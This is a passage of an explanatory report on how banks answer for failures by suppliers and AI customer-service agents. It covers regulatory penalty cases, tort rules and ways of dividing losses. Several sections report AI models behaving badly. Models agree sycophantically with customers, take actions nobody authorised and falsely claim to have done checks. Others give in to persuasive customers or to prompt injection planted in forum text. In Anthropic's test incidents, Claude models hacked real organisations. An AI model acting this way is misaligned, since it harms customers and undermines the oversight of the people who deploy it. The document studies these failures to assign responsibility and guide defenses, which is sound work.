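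## What regulators have punished when a supplier failed

Penalty decisions show what regulators have punished and how heavily, which guidance alone does not. In each of the five cases below, a regulator penalized a financial firm after its supplier failed. None involved a language model. The firms settled every case, so no court tested the regulators' account of the facts.

### Capital One's call centers

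The closest human parallel to a customer-facing AI agent is a call center run by another company. From August 2010 to January 2012, most Capital One customers had to phone one to activate new credit cards. According to the CFPB's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2012), some customers finished in two minutes or less. Those with weaker credit or low credit limits stayed on the line for seven or eight minutes while a representative tried to sell them extra products. The main one was payment protection, which could cancel a customer's minimum payments for up to a year if she lost her job or became disabled.

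Capital One wrote the scripts, but the representatives often departed from or misinterpreted them. They told customers that the products would improve their credit scores, and confirmed to one that payment protection "only costs 99 cents". They also signed up unemployed people who could not claim all the benefits, sometimes by treating them as self-employed. Customers who phoned to cancel often heard the same false claims.

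The CFPB found that Capital One's monitoring and quality checks had "failed to prevent, identify, or correct" the call centers' misleading sales practices. It did not find that the bank had told the call centers to mislead anyone. But the legal violation was the deception itself, and the CFPB treated the call-center staff's false statements as the bank's own. Better monitoring would therefore have reduced the harm without giving the bank a defense.

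Capital One had to refund about $140 million to two million customers, or roughly $70 each. Some had made payment protection claims that the bank rejected because they were already unemployed or disabled when they bought the protection. These customers received the average benefit for that type of claim if it was more than their refund. The CFPB also barred the bank from having anyone else, including the call centers, reimburse its $25 million penalty.

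### Liberty's phone insurance

Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe mainly insured businesses until 2010, when it began to insure mobile phones in Britain. A partner, which the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) does not name, designed the policies and handled claims and complaints. Liberty kept a small share of the premiums and passed all the losses, through reinsurance, to companies connected to the partner. It therefore had little money at stake in how the partner treated customers.

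The partner unfairly refused about 6,000 claims because customers had not installed a particular app. From August 2012 it also used voice-analytics software to analyse how people answered questions when their claims looked suspicious. The FCA found that the partner relied too heavily on this software and rejected some claims as fraudulent without enough evidence. The partner often told customers only that they had provided "inconsistent information", which made it hard for them to answer the accusation.

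Liberty seems to have understood little or nothing about the software until June 2014, and a year later it was still trying to find out how the partner had used it. An insurer needs to know what decisions a supplier's software influences and how often people later reverse them, though it does not need every technical detail. The partner became suspicious of the software when it noticed how many refusals it was overturning after customers complained. A bank could watch for the same sign by counting how often employees have to correct what an AI agent told customers.

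Liberty's board knew before the deal that the company had little experience with consumers. Liberty then received complaint figures that it considered inadequate and asked for better ones, but was slow to follow up. In late 2013 it proposed two full-time compliance jobs to oversee the partner. The partner objected that this would duplicate its own work, and Liberty dropped the plan but appointed a relationship manager.

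The FCA based the fine on the size of the business. It started with 10% of the £83.8 million in premiums, cut that by a tenth, mainly because customers had received prompt redress, and then gave a 30% discount for early settlement. This left £5,280,800, more than the £3.1 million that customers received. By the same method, a bank with £50 million in mortgage revenue could face a starting figure of £5 million for an AI agent's false statements, even if they had cost customers far less. But the scale runs from 0% to 20%, so the regulator could choose a lower percentage for a brief error.

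### Raphaels Bank's card processor

Raphaels, a small British bank, issued prepaid cards. It hired other companies to manage the card programs, and they hired a processor to approve the payments. Raphaels had only a limited agreement with the processor, mainly so that it could take control in an emergency. A bank that buys an AI agent from an integrator has a similarly distant relationship with the model provider, and often has no direct agreement with it.

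Early on December 24, 2015, two of the processor's seven database systems failed. Its recovery plan assumed that all seven would fail together, so the processor had to build a standby system by hand. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2019), 3,367 customers lost the use of their cards for more than eight hours. The worst-affected program paid wages mainly to seasonal workers, many of whom had little other money.

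Raphaels had received several warnings. A similar fault at the same processor in April 2014 had affected 57 customers, and the bank had not investigated the cause. That year, a reviewer noted that the processor's continuity plan did not cover everyday system failures. The FCA found no evidence that anyone followed this up. In the year before the outage, the bank's own reviews of two program managers found that they were not monitoring the processor adequately. The PRA had fined Raphaels for earlier outsourcing failures six weeks before the Christmas Eve outage.

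The 2014 fault is perhaps the most useful part of the case for a bank with an AI agent. The FCA treated Raphaels' failure to investigate it as a breach in its own right, although a bank could easily treat an error that affects 57 customers as an isolated incident, especially when the supplier reports a fix. The FCA also increased the fine partly because Raphaels had not checked whether the 2015 outage had harmed its customers.

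### Morgan Stanley's moving company

In 2014 Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to remove the equipment from two data centers and erase the data. The work took place in 2016. The moving company had no experience erasing data. It had bid for the work with a specialist but stopped using the specialist early in the project. It then sold unerased equipment to another company without telling Morgan Stanley, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and securities markets.

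Morgan Stanley could have discovered the change. It had direct access to the specialist's database, which tracked the equipment, but did not monitor it. It also received certificates on the new company's letterhead without reviewing them, and it kept paying for erasure that was not happening. In May 2017 it lowered the moving company's risk rating from moderate to low, two months after learning of problems with its records. That October, a consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought hard drives in an online auction and could see Morgan Stanley's data on them.

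In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC criticized how Morgan Stanley's two banks had chosen and monitored the supplier, assessed the risk of subcontractors and kept track of customer data. The OCC did not have to show that anyone had misused the data. The SEC later fined the group's brokerage business as well. According to its announcement, *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), about 15 million customers were affected and most of the equipment was still missing.

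An integrator can also replace a model provider without telling the bank. A contract that requires notice helps, but somebody at the bank still has to read the notice and know what to test.

The OCC found both unsafe or unsound practices and a breach of the information security guidelines. Regulators have since narrowed what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, but the guidelines are still enforceable, so an American bank could probably face a similar penalty today if an AI agent's supplier mishandled customers' data.

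### TSB's new banking platform

The Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB in 2015. TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build and operate a new platform. SABIS relied on 85 other companies.

TSB moved most of its operations to the platform over a weekend in April 2018. Online and telephone banking failed for many customers, long lines formed in busy branches, and some customers' data leaked. TSB received 225,492 complaints and did not return to normal until December, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022).

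The FCA found that TSB had not formally and comprehensively checked SABIS's capability when it decided to proceed. TSB also cut back a test of its data centers that would probably have revealed one of the main faults. Before the move, SABIS sent a letter about its readiness that cited confirmations from its most important suppliers. The FCA described these documents as partly "statements of good intention or expectation rather than statements of fact". All but one listed unfinished tasks or tests, but TSB did not ask for an updated letter.

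An integrator might similarly write that it expects a new model to meet the bank's accuracy target. The bank cannot learn from this how often the AI agent gets fees wrong, so it needs the results of a test on its own procedures.

Belonging to the same group as SABIS did not excuse TSB. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* that the regulators had no power to take enforcement action against SABIS. The regulators instead fined TSB for managing SABIS badly.

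### The executive who answered for the supplier

The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 in April 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing adequately. The PRA's *Final Notice* lists the bank's technology and its relationship with SABIS among his responsibilities. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules.

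Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank has to record each executive's responsibilities in advance. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2019) on Raphaels, banks have also had to make a senior manager responsible for compliance with the outsourcing rules since November 2017. That manager can delegate the work, including to an outside supplier or another company in the group, but stays accountable for it. In a case against the manager, the regulator has to prove that she did not take reasonable steps.

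Liberty's case shows why this might help. For more than three years, nobody in Liberty's business was specifically responsible for overseeing the partner. The regime did not yet apply to insurers, but the FCA thought it would probably have clarified responsibility on the board and might have prevented or reduced many of the failings. However, the FCA was judging its own rules, and a named executive does not guarantee good oversight, since TSB was already subject to the regime for most of its migration project.

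Responsibility for what an AI agent says can easily go unassigned. If the head of technology manages the integrator and the head of mortgages sets the fee policy, each could reasonably think the other is checking what the agent tells customers about fees. The bank should assign this job to one of them in writing. That executive would want a record of the tests she requested, the results she saw and what she did about them. A record showing that she requested a test but launched the agent before the results arrived would do her more harm than good.

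The United States has no equivalent regime for banks. American regulators can fine or ban bank executives, but they generally have to prove misconduct by the executive herself, not just a failure in the area she managed. The OCC's order against Morgan Stanley left open the possibility of action against individuals.

### The pattern in the penalties

| Firm | What it outsourced | Main duty breached | Penalties | Redress for customers |
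|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Card-activation and sales calls | Not to deceive consumers | $25 million (CFPB); $35 million (OCC, which also covered unfair billing) | About $140 million for the misleading sales |
| Liberty | Claims and complaints for phone insurance | To control its affairs and treat customers fairly | £5,280,800 (FCA) | £3.1 million, paid by the partner |
| Raphaels | Management of card programs and approval of payments | To act with care and manage risk | £775,100 (FCA); £1,121,512 (PRA) | None |
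| Morgan Stanley | Disposal of data equipment | To protect customers' information | $60 million (OCC); $35 million (SEC) | None ordered; a class action settled separately for $60 million |
| TSB | Building and running a banking platform | To act with care and control its affairs | £29.75 million (FCA); £18.9 million (PRA) | £32.7 million |

In every case except Capital One's, the regulators punished the firm mainly for choosing a supplier badly, failing to monitor it or responding poorly to warnings. The supplier's error prompted the investigation and showed how much harm weak oversight could do, but the error itself was not the violation. Raphaels might well have avoided a fine for the same outage if it had investigated the 2014 fault and insisted on a better recovery plan.

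These cases cannot show how often good oversight protects a firm. A regulator that investigates a supplier's failure and finds that the bank oversaw the supplier properly usually has no reason to publish a penalty notice. Weak oversight also tends to stay hidden while the supplier performs well.

Capital One's case shows the risk of relying too heavily on the general pattern. Its suppliers talked to customers, and a law against deception applies to what customers hear. A bank whose AI agent misstates a fee could therefore be charged with deception, because the statement was false, and with poor oversight, because nobody caught it. Good monitoring is a defence only against the oversight charge.

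Redress can also exceed what a court would award in damages. Capital One had to refund broad groups of customers without examining what each had heard on the phone. In the second phase of Liberty's redress, the partner paid customers whose claims it might have refused unfairly, without establishing whether it had. In the mortgage example, a regulator that took this approach would want the bank to return the fee to all 300 customers who repaid, a total of $360,000. A court awarding damages for misrepresentation would give nothing to the 60 who had to repay anyway. It would award $900 to each of the other 240, after deducting the interest they saved, for a total of $216,000.

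Regulators have also begun to act against financial firms over AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts that it had not tested its underwriting models properly for discrimination, and that one of them put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The models helped decide who got a loan and on what terms. They did not talk to customers, so this prominent case offers little guidance on AI agents. Capital One's call centers remain the better guide to how regulators treat a false answer or a departure from a script.

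### Call-center staff and AI agents

The reasoning in Capital One's case would apply to an AI agent with little change. The CFPB needed to know only what a representative told customers and whether it was likely to mislead them, not why she had departed from the script. A bank would therefore not help its case by arguing that its AI agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

The comparison with a call center is less exact for supervision. Suppose one of a bank's 200 call-center employees misunderstands the early-repayment fee. If calls are spread evenly, she will mislead about one caller in 200. If an AI agent's fee document is wrong, the agent may mislead every customer who asks. But the integrator can correct the error for all customers in minutes by replacing the document, whereas retraining 200 people might take weeks. A regulator could therefore reasonably expect a bank to correct an AI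 agent faster than a call center.

Some errors are harder to fix. An AI agent may have the right document and still invent a waiver in one conversation out of a hundred. This looks more like one careless employee's mistake, but the bank can't fix it by taking one person off the phones. It may have to stop the agent from discussing waivers at all until the bank finds the cause.

Transcripts make monitoring easier because a bank can search every conversation its AI agent has had, whereas call-center supervisors traditionally listened to a small sample of calls. But the bank will then struggle to claim that it could not have known about a problem. Morgan Stanley had access to the tracking database, but this did not help it because nobody looked. A bank that stores 50,000 transcripts a week without reviewing any would be in a similar position.

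To find out why a call-center employee told a customer that a product cost 99 cents, an investigator can ask her. She may lie, but she may also reveal that her manager told her to say it, or that everyone on her team did the same. An AI agent can also give an explanation, but it may have little to do with what caused the answer. Engineers can instead ask the system the customer's question hundreds of times, with and without a document they suspect caused the error. For this test, they need the same model, instructions and documents that were in use at the time. If the integrator has kept only the transcript, the bank may never learn why the AI agent gave that answer.

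Discipline has no direct equivalent for an AI agent either. A representative who misleads customers can lose her job, and her colleagues will notice. The bank can't deter an AI agent this way, so it has to rely on controls around the agent and on the people who maintain them. The CFPB required Capital One's future supplier contracts to provide for training staff in consumer law. For an AI agent, the bank could put the relevant rules into the agent's standing instructions and test whether it follows them. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the integrator changed the model, because an instruction that works well with one model may work badly with the next.

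## Errors, misalignment and manipulation: who could have prevented the harm

A bank that has refunded its mortgage customers will want to recover some of the money from whoever caused the false statement. The customers and the regulator could make most of their case without knowing the cause. But unless the contract settles the matter, the bank's claim against the integrator or the model provider will usually depend on fault, so the bank has to show what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

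Three kinds of failure can lead an AI agent to make the same statement about a waived fee. In an *honest error*, the agent tries to apply the bank's policy but gets it wrong, perhaps because a document is missing or out of date. In *misaligned behavior*, the agent pursues a goal the bank did not intend, such as pleasing the customer, without an outsider causing it to do so. In *manipulation*, an outsider causes the failure through prompt injection or by persuading the agent to break the rules.

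### Honest errors

Sierra, the integrator behind SoFi's AI agent, publishes a family of tests called tau-bench. One language model plays a customer and another plays the AI agent, which has to help the customer without breaking the company's policies. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a version that simulates a bank, gives the AI agent 698 documents about the bank's products and procedures and sets it 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten actions in the bank's systems. The AI agent passes only if the bank's database ends up exactly right.

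In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on its first try. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) later reported a record of 37.4%, and by the start of December Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. AI agents fail fewer than half of their real customers, because the test's designers chose tasks in which several policies interact, and most people ask simpler questions. On Sierra's older airline, retail and telecom tests, leading models routinely pass more than 80%.

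The banking test is more useful for showing why the models failed. Shi and colleagues also gave each model exactly the documents that a task required, so that poor searching could not cause a failure. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 24.7% to 39.7%, so better searching would have helped it with about 15 tasks in a hundred. It still failed about 60 in a hundred when it had the right documents. Without any documents, the models averaged about 2%.

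These results correspond roughly to the work of different companies. The bank writes the documents, and if the fee schedule is missing or out of date, nobody else can know the right fee. The integrator builds the search, and pasting the whole library into the model's input is not a workable substitute, since the best score with that method was only about 12%. The model provider trains the model that misreads a page, but the integrator chose that model and could have tested it on the bank's procedures.

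Vague questions caused about 23% of the failures. One simulated customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many models assumed that she meant credit cards. The same kind of assumption could harm a mortgage customer. Suppose the bank waives the early-repayment fee only for people who move their mortgage to a new home. A customer asks whether she can repay early without a fee, and the AI agent assumes that she is moving. The bank could have put the condition in the same sentence as the waiver, and the integrator could have made the AI agent ask whether she was moving.

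### Misaligned behavior

Language models tend to agree with people at the expense of the truth, a problem known as sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research showing that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. An integrator whose product always uses a provider's latest version can inherit such a change without altering anything itself.

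Agreeing with a customer's false claim is the most obvious form of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes it from accepting a false premise and building on it. If a customer asks how to repay "before the free period ends", the AI agent might explain the procedure without mentioning that there is no free period. A filter for false statements about fees could easily miss this reply, because the reply contains none.

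An AI agent can also do more than the customer asked for. Sierra found that many models completed the correct actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes models that promise to follow a procedure, such as reading every file individually, and then take a shortcut. A bank's AI agent might similarly tell a customer that it has checked her waiver with the mortgage team when it hasn't. The transcript would include the false claim, and only the log of the agent's actions would reveal that no check took place.

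The model provider can reduce these tendencies through training, which the integrator and the bank usually cannot do. The integrator can test how the AI agent responds to customers who plead or complain, and add a filter for statements about fees. The bank can keep waivers out of the AI agent's job. It should also choose its measures of success carefully, because an integrator that has to raise customer satisfaction scores may adjust the instructions until the AI agent says yes too often.

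A single transcript rarely shows whether a false answer was an honest error or an attempt to please. Engineers can test this by repeating the conversation many times with the correct fee schedule, with some customers asking neutrally and others clearly hoping for a waiver. If the agent offers the waiver mainly to the hopeful customers, the false answer was not caused by an error in the fee schedule.

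### Persuasive customers and planted text

Customers can push an AI agent into breaking a rule, as happened at the small British shop with the 80% discount. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers who knew a company's policies and used them to exploit its AI agent. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers who saw only the conversation, not the agent's written policy, which expressly prohibited what they wanted.

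The customers had a plausible story and kept trying after a refusal. Across 17 retail scenarios and their variations, the failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. These figures overstate how often the customers succeeded, because they include some cases in which the AI agent resisted the customer but then failed to complete a legitimate request. When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Sending the policy again just before the attack made no real difference for the two models the researchers tested this way.

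A bank therefore cannot rely on a clear instruction alone. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two defenses that check an action before it takes effect, and each still left a failure rate of about 30%. Withholding the agent's power to waive fees is a more dependable way to prevent the largest losses. A customer who persuades the agent to break its instructions usually harms the firm rather than herself.

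Prompt injection can harm a customer who has done nothing wrong. In a test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a user asked a telecom company's AI agent to summarize a discussion on a web forum. Text that an attacker had planted in the discussion led the agent to refund a non-refundable order. The agent then produced an ordinary summary, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

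*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their policies, through planted text and by other means. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. That rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker, since ten attempts raised the success rate to nearly 100% for most models.

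*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition focused on planted text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's final reply also hid it from the user. Contestants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

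Model providers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table draws on press accounts of three 2026 cards: VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and The Decoder on Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Success rate for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
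| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | User tries to override the instructions | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the model reads | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

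Models have quickly become harder to manipulate, but the same model can be safe in one setting and easy to manipulate in another. A bank should therefore ask for test results from a setting like its own. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

All three companies can help guard against planted text. The model provider trains the model to resist it. The integrator can separate outside text from instructions and use conventional code to check any action that the text might have prompted. The bank decides which outside sources the AI agent reads and what it can change in an account.

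### The Drift thefts

An AI agent can also cause a loss without making a mistake. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens (digital keys) that let Drift reach clients' records in systems such as Salesforce. Attackers got into Salesloft's code repository between March and June 2025 and later stole the tokens. In August they used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organizations, then searched the data for passwords and more keys.

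The failure at Drift was in the tools and permissions. The attackers did not have to deceive its language model, so a model provider could not have prevented the failure. Salesloft could have, by guarding its code and its clients' tokens better. Some clients could also have protected themselves. The attackers tried a token belonging to Okta, a company that manages logins, and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that did lose data, told its customers that it was responsible for its choice of tools.

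### Anthropic's test intrusions

Responsibility is harder to divide for four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. An outside partner built the exercises involved in these incidents. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration inside the partner's test environment.

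Anthropic had described three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. By September, it faulted the models for explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and for recklessly continuing with the task when this could do harm.

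Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran it with clearer signs that it was not, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the exercise's scope. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. The models' conduct was also a cause, because an open connection does no damage by itself. A bank could face the same combination if an integrator mistakenly gave an AI agent the power to waive fees and the model then used that power in breach of the bank's policy. The incidents are poor evidence of how often this might happen, because Anthropic's models had instructions to attack a target and ran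 without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

### Proving the cause

To recover money for negligence, the bank generally has to prove that another company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss, but much of the evidence belongs to that company.

| Record | What it helps to show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the customer read | Integrator and bank |
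| Retrieved passages | Whether an old fee schedule reached the model | Integrator; the bank has the documents' history |
| Versions of the standing instructions | Whether the errors began after a change | Integrator |
| Model version and host | Which model answered, and where it ran | Integrator |
| Tool calls and filter results | What the AI agent did, and whether a check ran | Integrator; the bank can see changes in its own systems |
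| Training and safety tests | Whether the provider knew of a weakness | Model provider |

The Drift attackers tried to hide their activity by deleting the search jobs they had run in Salesforce, but the underlying logs remained, so clients could still investigate. An integrator that deletes its logs after 30 days would leave the bank worse off than Drift's clients.

A model's name is not enough to identify what produced an answer. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs the same airline test on models at different hosting companies, because the host can affect the results. Providers can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic announced it would alter, without telling the user, how Fable 5 handled certain requests about AI development. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after protests, and now an older model visibly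 takes over instead. The plan did not concern customer service, but a similar change could leave an integrator with accurate logs and no explanation for a new kind of error.

Even with complete records, replaying the conversation may produce a different answer. On Sierra's banking test, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on the first try but passed only 20.6% four times in a row. One correct replay therefore does not prove that the original wrong answer was a fluke. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

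Engineers get better evidence by running the agent repeatedly with and without a suspect document, but even this may not establish the cause. If the false waiver appears in 900 of 1,000 runs with an old fee schedule and in five of 1,000 without it, the schedule is almost certainly the cause. If it appears 40 times with the schedule and 30 times without it, the schedule explains only about a quarter of the false answers. Civil courts usually decide causation on what is more likely than not, so in the second case the bank might prove that someone carelessly left the old schedule in place but not that this caused the loss.

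The company that holds the evidence can also misread it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It later searched 481 million with Claude's help. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It has since given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to its employees. A bank is unlikely to get that much cooperation from a model provider it has no contract with.

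Courts sometimes help a claimant who cannot know which of several defendants was careless. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The Supreme Court of California let him proceed against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and left them to explain what had happened. A misled customer could try to use this reasoning against the bank and its suppliers. It would help the bank less in a claim against those suppliers, because the bank chose the integrator and could have demanded the logs.

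### The case for charging the cheapest preventer

If several companies could have prevented the harm, one influential answer is to charge the one that could have done so at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once customers have lost money, some company has to bear the loss, and moving it to another company does not undo it. The choice matters mainly because of its effect on future behavior.
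2. A company that expects to bear a loss will pay for a precaution that costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent.
3. The companies' costs of prevention differ, and a court or legislature can tell roughly whose are lowest.
4. The law should keep the total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.
5. The law should therefore put the loss on the company that could have prevented it most cheaply.

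The fourth premise is a value judgment. Someone who thinks the most blameworthy company should pay, whatever the effect on costs, can reject it. The third is a factual claim and the hardest premise to defend for AI agents.

Gabison and Xian note that under this theory, users' difficulty in detecting or fixing defects is a reason to make the suppliers liable. This reasoning is persuasive when a model misreads a document, but much less so when the bank supplied the wrong document.

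In negligence cases, American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If an AI agent has a 5% chance of causing a $360,000 loss, the expected loss is $18,000, so a company that refuses to spend $10,000 on a filter that would prevent it is careless. Several companies can fail this test at once, whereas Calabresi's argument, which courts do not apply directly, is about which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

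### Where the argument runs into trouble

Companies often share control over an AI agent, and one company's precaution may depend on another's. Shi and colleagues measured the share of necessary documents that a search tool found. It found 57% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the queries, but only 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with its reasoning turned off. It would be difficult to decide whether the search tool or the model had caused a missed document. If the law puts the whole loss on one company, the other has less reason to be careful.

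The Drift thefts pose a similar problem. Salesloft could have protected every client by securing its tokens once, which would presumably have cost less than having 700 organizations each restrict their connections. But a client that restricts its connections is also protected when another supplier loses a token. It would be sensible to expect both the supplier and the client to take these precautions, and to divide the loss between them if neither did.

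The bank and the model provider also have unequal information. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring will be enough for AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A bank could prevent some errors for a few hundred dollars if it knew about them, but the provider may be the only one who knows that a new version of the model is more sycophantic. A rule based only on the price of the precaution would leave the bank with the loss. In 1972, Calabresi and the lawyer Jon Hirschoff suggested a better question: who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result? Under that test, a provider that knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it would have a poor case for leaving the loss with the bank.

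Assigning an employee to watch the AI agent often looks like the cheapest precaution. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person can take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, who had misread the situation partly because of that light.

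A bank could easily put an employee in the same position. If she must follow 500 conversations in a 40-hour week, she has less than five minutes for each. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a successful prompt injection may leave no trace in the final reply, and that the full logs are too long for people to inspect effectively. The bank should not blame her for missing something her screen did not show or she had no time to read. But if she noticed repeated promises of a waiver, had the power to stop them and did nothing, she shares the fault.

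### Both versions of the mortgage example

In the first version of the example, no outsider interferes. Suppose the bank could spend $1,000 to check for old fee schedules each time its fees change. The integrator could spend $10,000 to build a filter that compares statements about fees with the current schedule. Spread over 50 client banks, that comes to $200 each.

The integrator seems to have been able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but this depends on the cause. If the bank had left an old schedule in place, the filter would have compared the false statement with that schedule and let it through. Only the bank's $1,000 check would have worked, so the bank should bear the loss. If the schedule was correct and the AI agent promised waivers to please customers, the filter would have caught the promises. The integrator then has the weaker position, particularly if it knew that the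 model tended to do this.

The bank might still share the loss because it failed to supervise the AI agent. Suppose a reasonable review of the transcripts would have exposed the problem after the first 100 false statements. If the customers who relied on the statements were spread evenly, 60 of them had read one by then, and their fees came to $72,000. A court could charge that amount to the integrator and divide the remaining $288,000 between the integrator and the bank according to their fault. The model provider, which did not know the bank's fees, would have a strong defense unless it had concealed a change that made the model more likely to invent a waiver.

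In the second version, an outsider planted the text. The outsider is the most blameworthy party but may be impossible to find. Because 500 customers received the same false answer, the outsider probably got the text into a source that the AI agent consulted for everyone, such as a public customer forum. Text in a document that one customer uploaded would normally affect only her own conversation.

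A more resistant model would have helped but might not have been enough. If the AI agent read the planted text in 50,000 conversations and the model resisted it 99% of the time, 500 customers would still have received the false answer. Stopping the AI agent from using the forum for questions about fees would have been cheaper and more reliable. Most of the loss should fall on the integrator if it included the forum by default without telling the bank, but on the bank if it insisted on including the forum after the integrator warned of the danger.

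## When a customer can claim against the supplier

A misled customer usually has no reason to sue anyone but the bank. The bank made the statement, holds her money and has a contract with her. But banks sometimes fail, and a bank's terms may force her into arbitration or stop her from joining a class action. She might then prefer to sue the integrator or the model provider, neither of which has promised her anything.

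The customer could argue that the bank and the integrator made their contract partly for her benefit, but commercial contracts often rule this out. So her claim will usually be in tort, where the main obstacle is that she has lost only money.

### The financial-loss rule

To win a negligence claim, a customer must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Courts readily find a duty when carelessness injures someone or damages property, but are much more reluctant when the only loss is financial. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), contractors digging up an English road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover another £1,767 in profit on metal it would have melted during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

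Judges worry that liability for financial loss would have no natural limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold accountants liable for carelessness to a lender who had relied on their audit. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A model provider could make the same argument, because it cannot know what the customers of thousands of businesses will do with its model's answers.

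An integrator knows much more, including which bank it is working for, what the AI agent will discuss and roughly how many customers will use it. The best American precedent for the bank's customers may be *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), another Cardozo decision. A seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of 905 bags. They overstated it, and the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to compensate the buyer, even though they had no contract with him, because the purpose of their job was to inform him. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* similarly limits liability for careless information to a group that the supplier intends to inform, or knows its client will inform.

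English customers could cite *Smith v. Eric S. Bush*, in which a surveyor had to compensate the buyer even though he worked for the mortgage lender. The integrator would cite *Williams v. Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), in which a couple opened a shop relying on a franchise company's careless profit forecasts. The company was wound up, so they sued the managing director, whose expertise the forecasts were based on. They lost because he had never taken on personal responsibility toward them. A bank's customer is in a similar position if she has never heard of the integrator and relied only on the bank's name.

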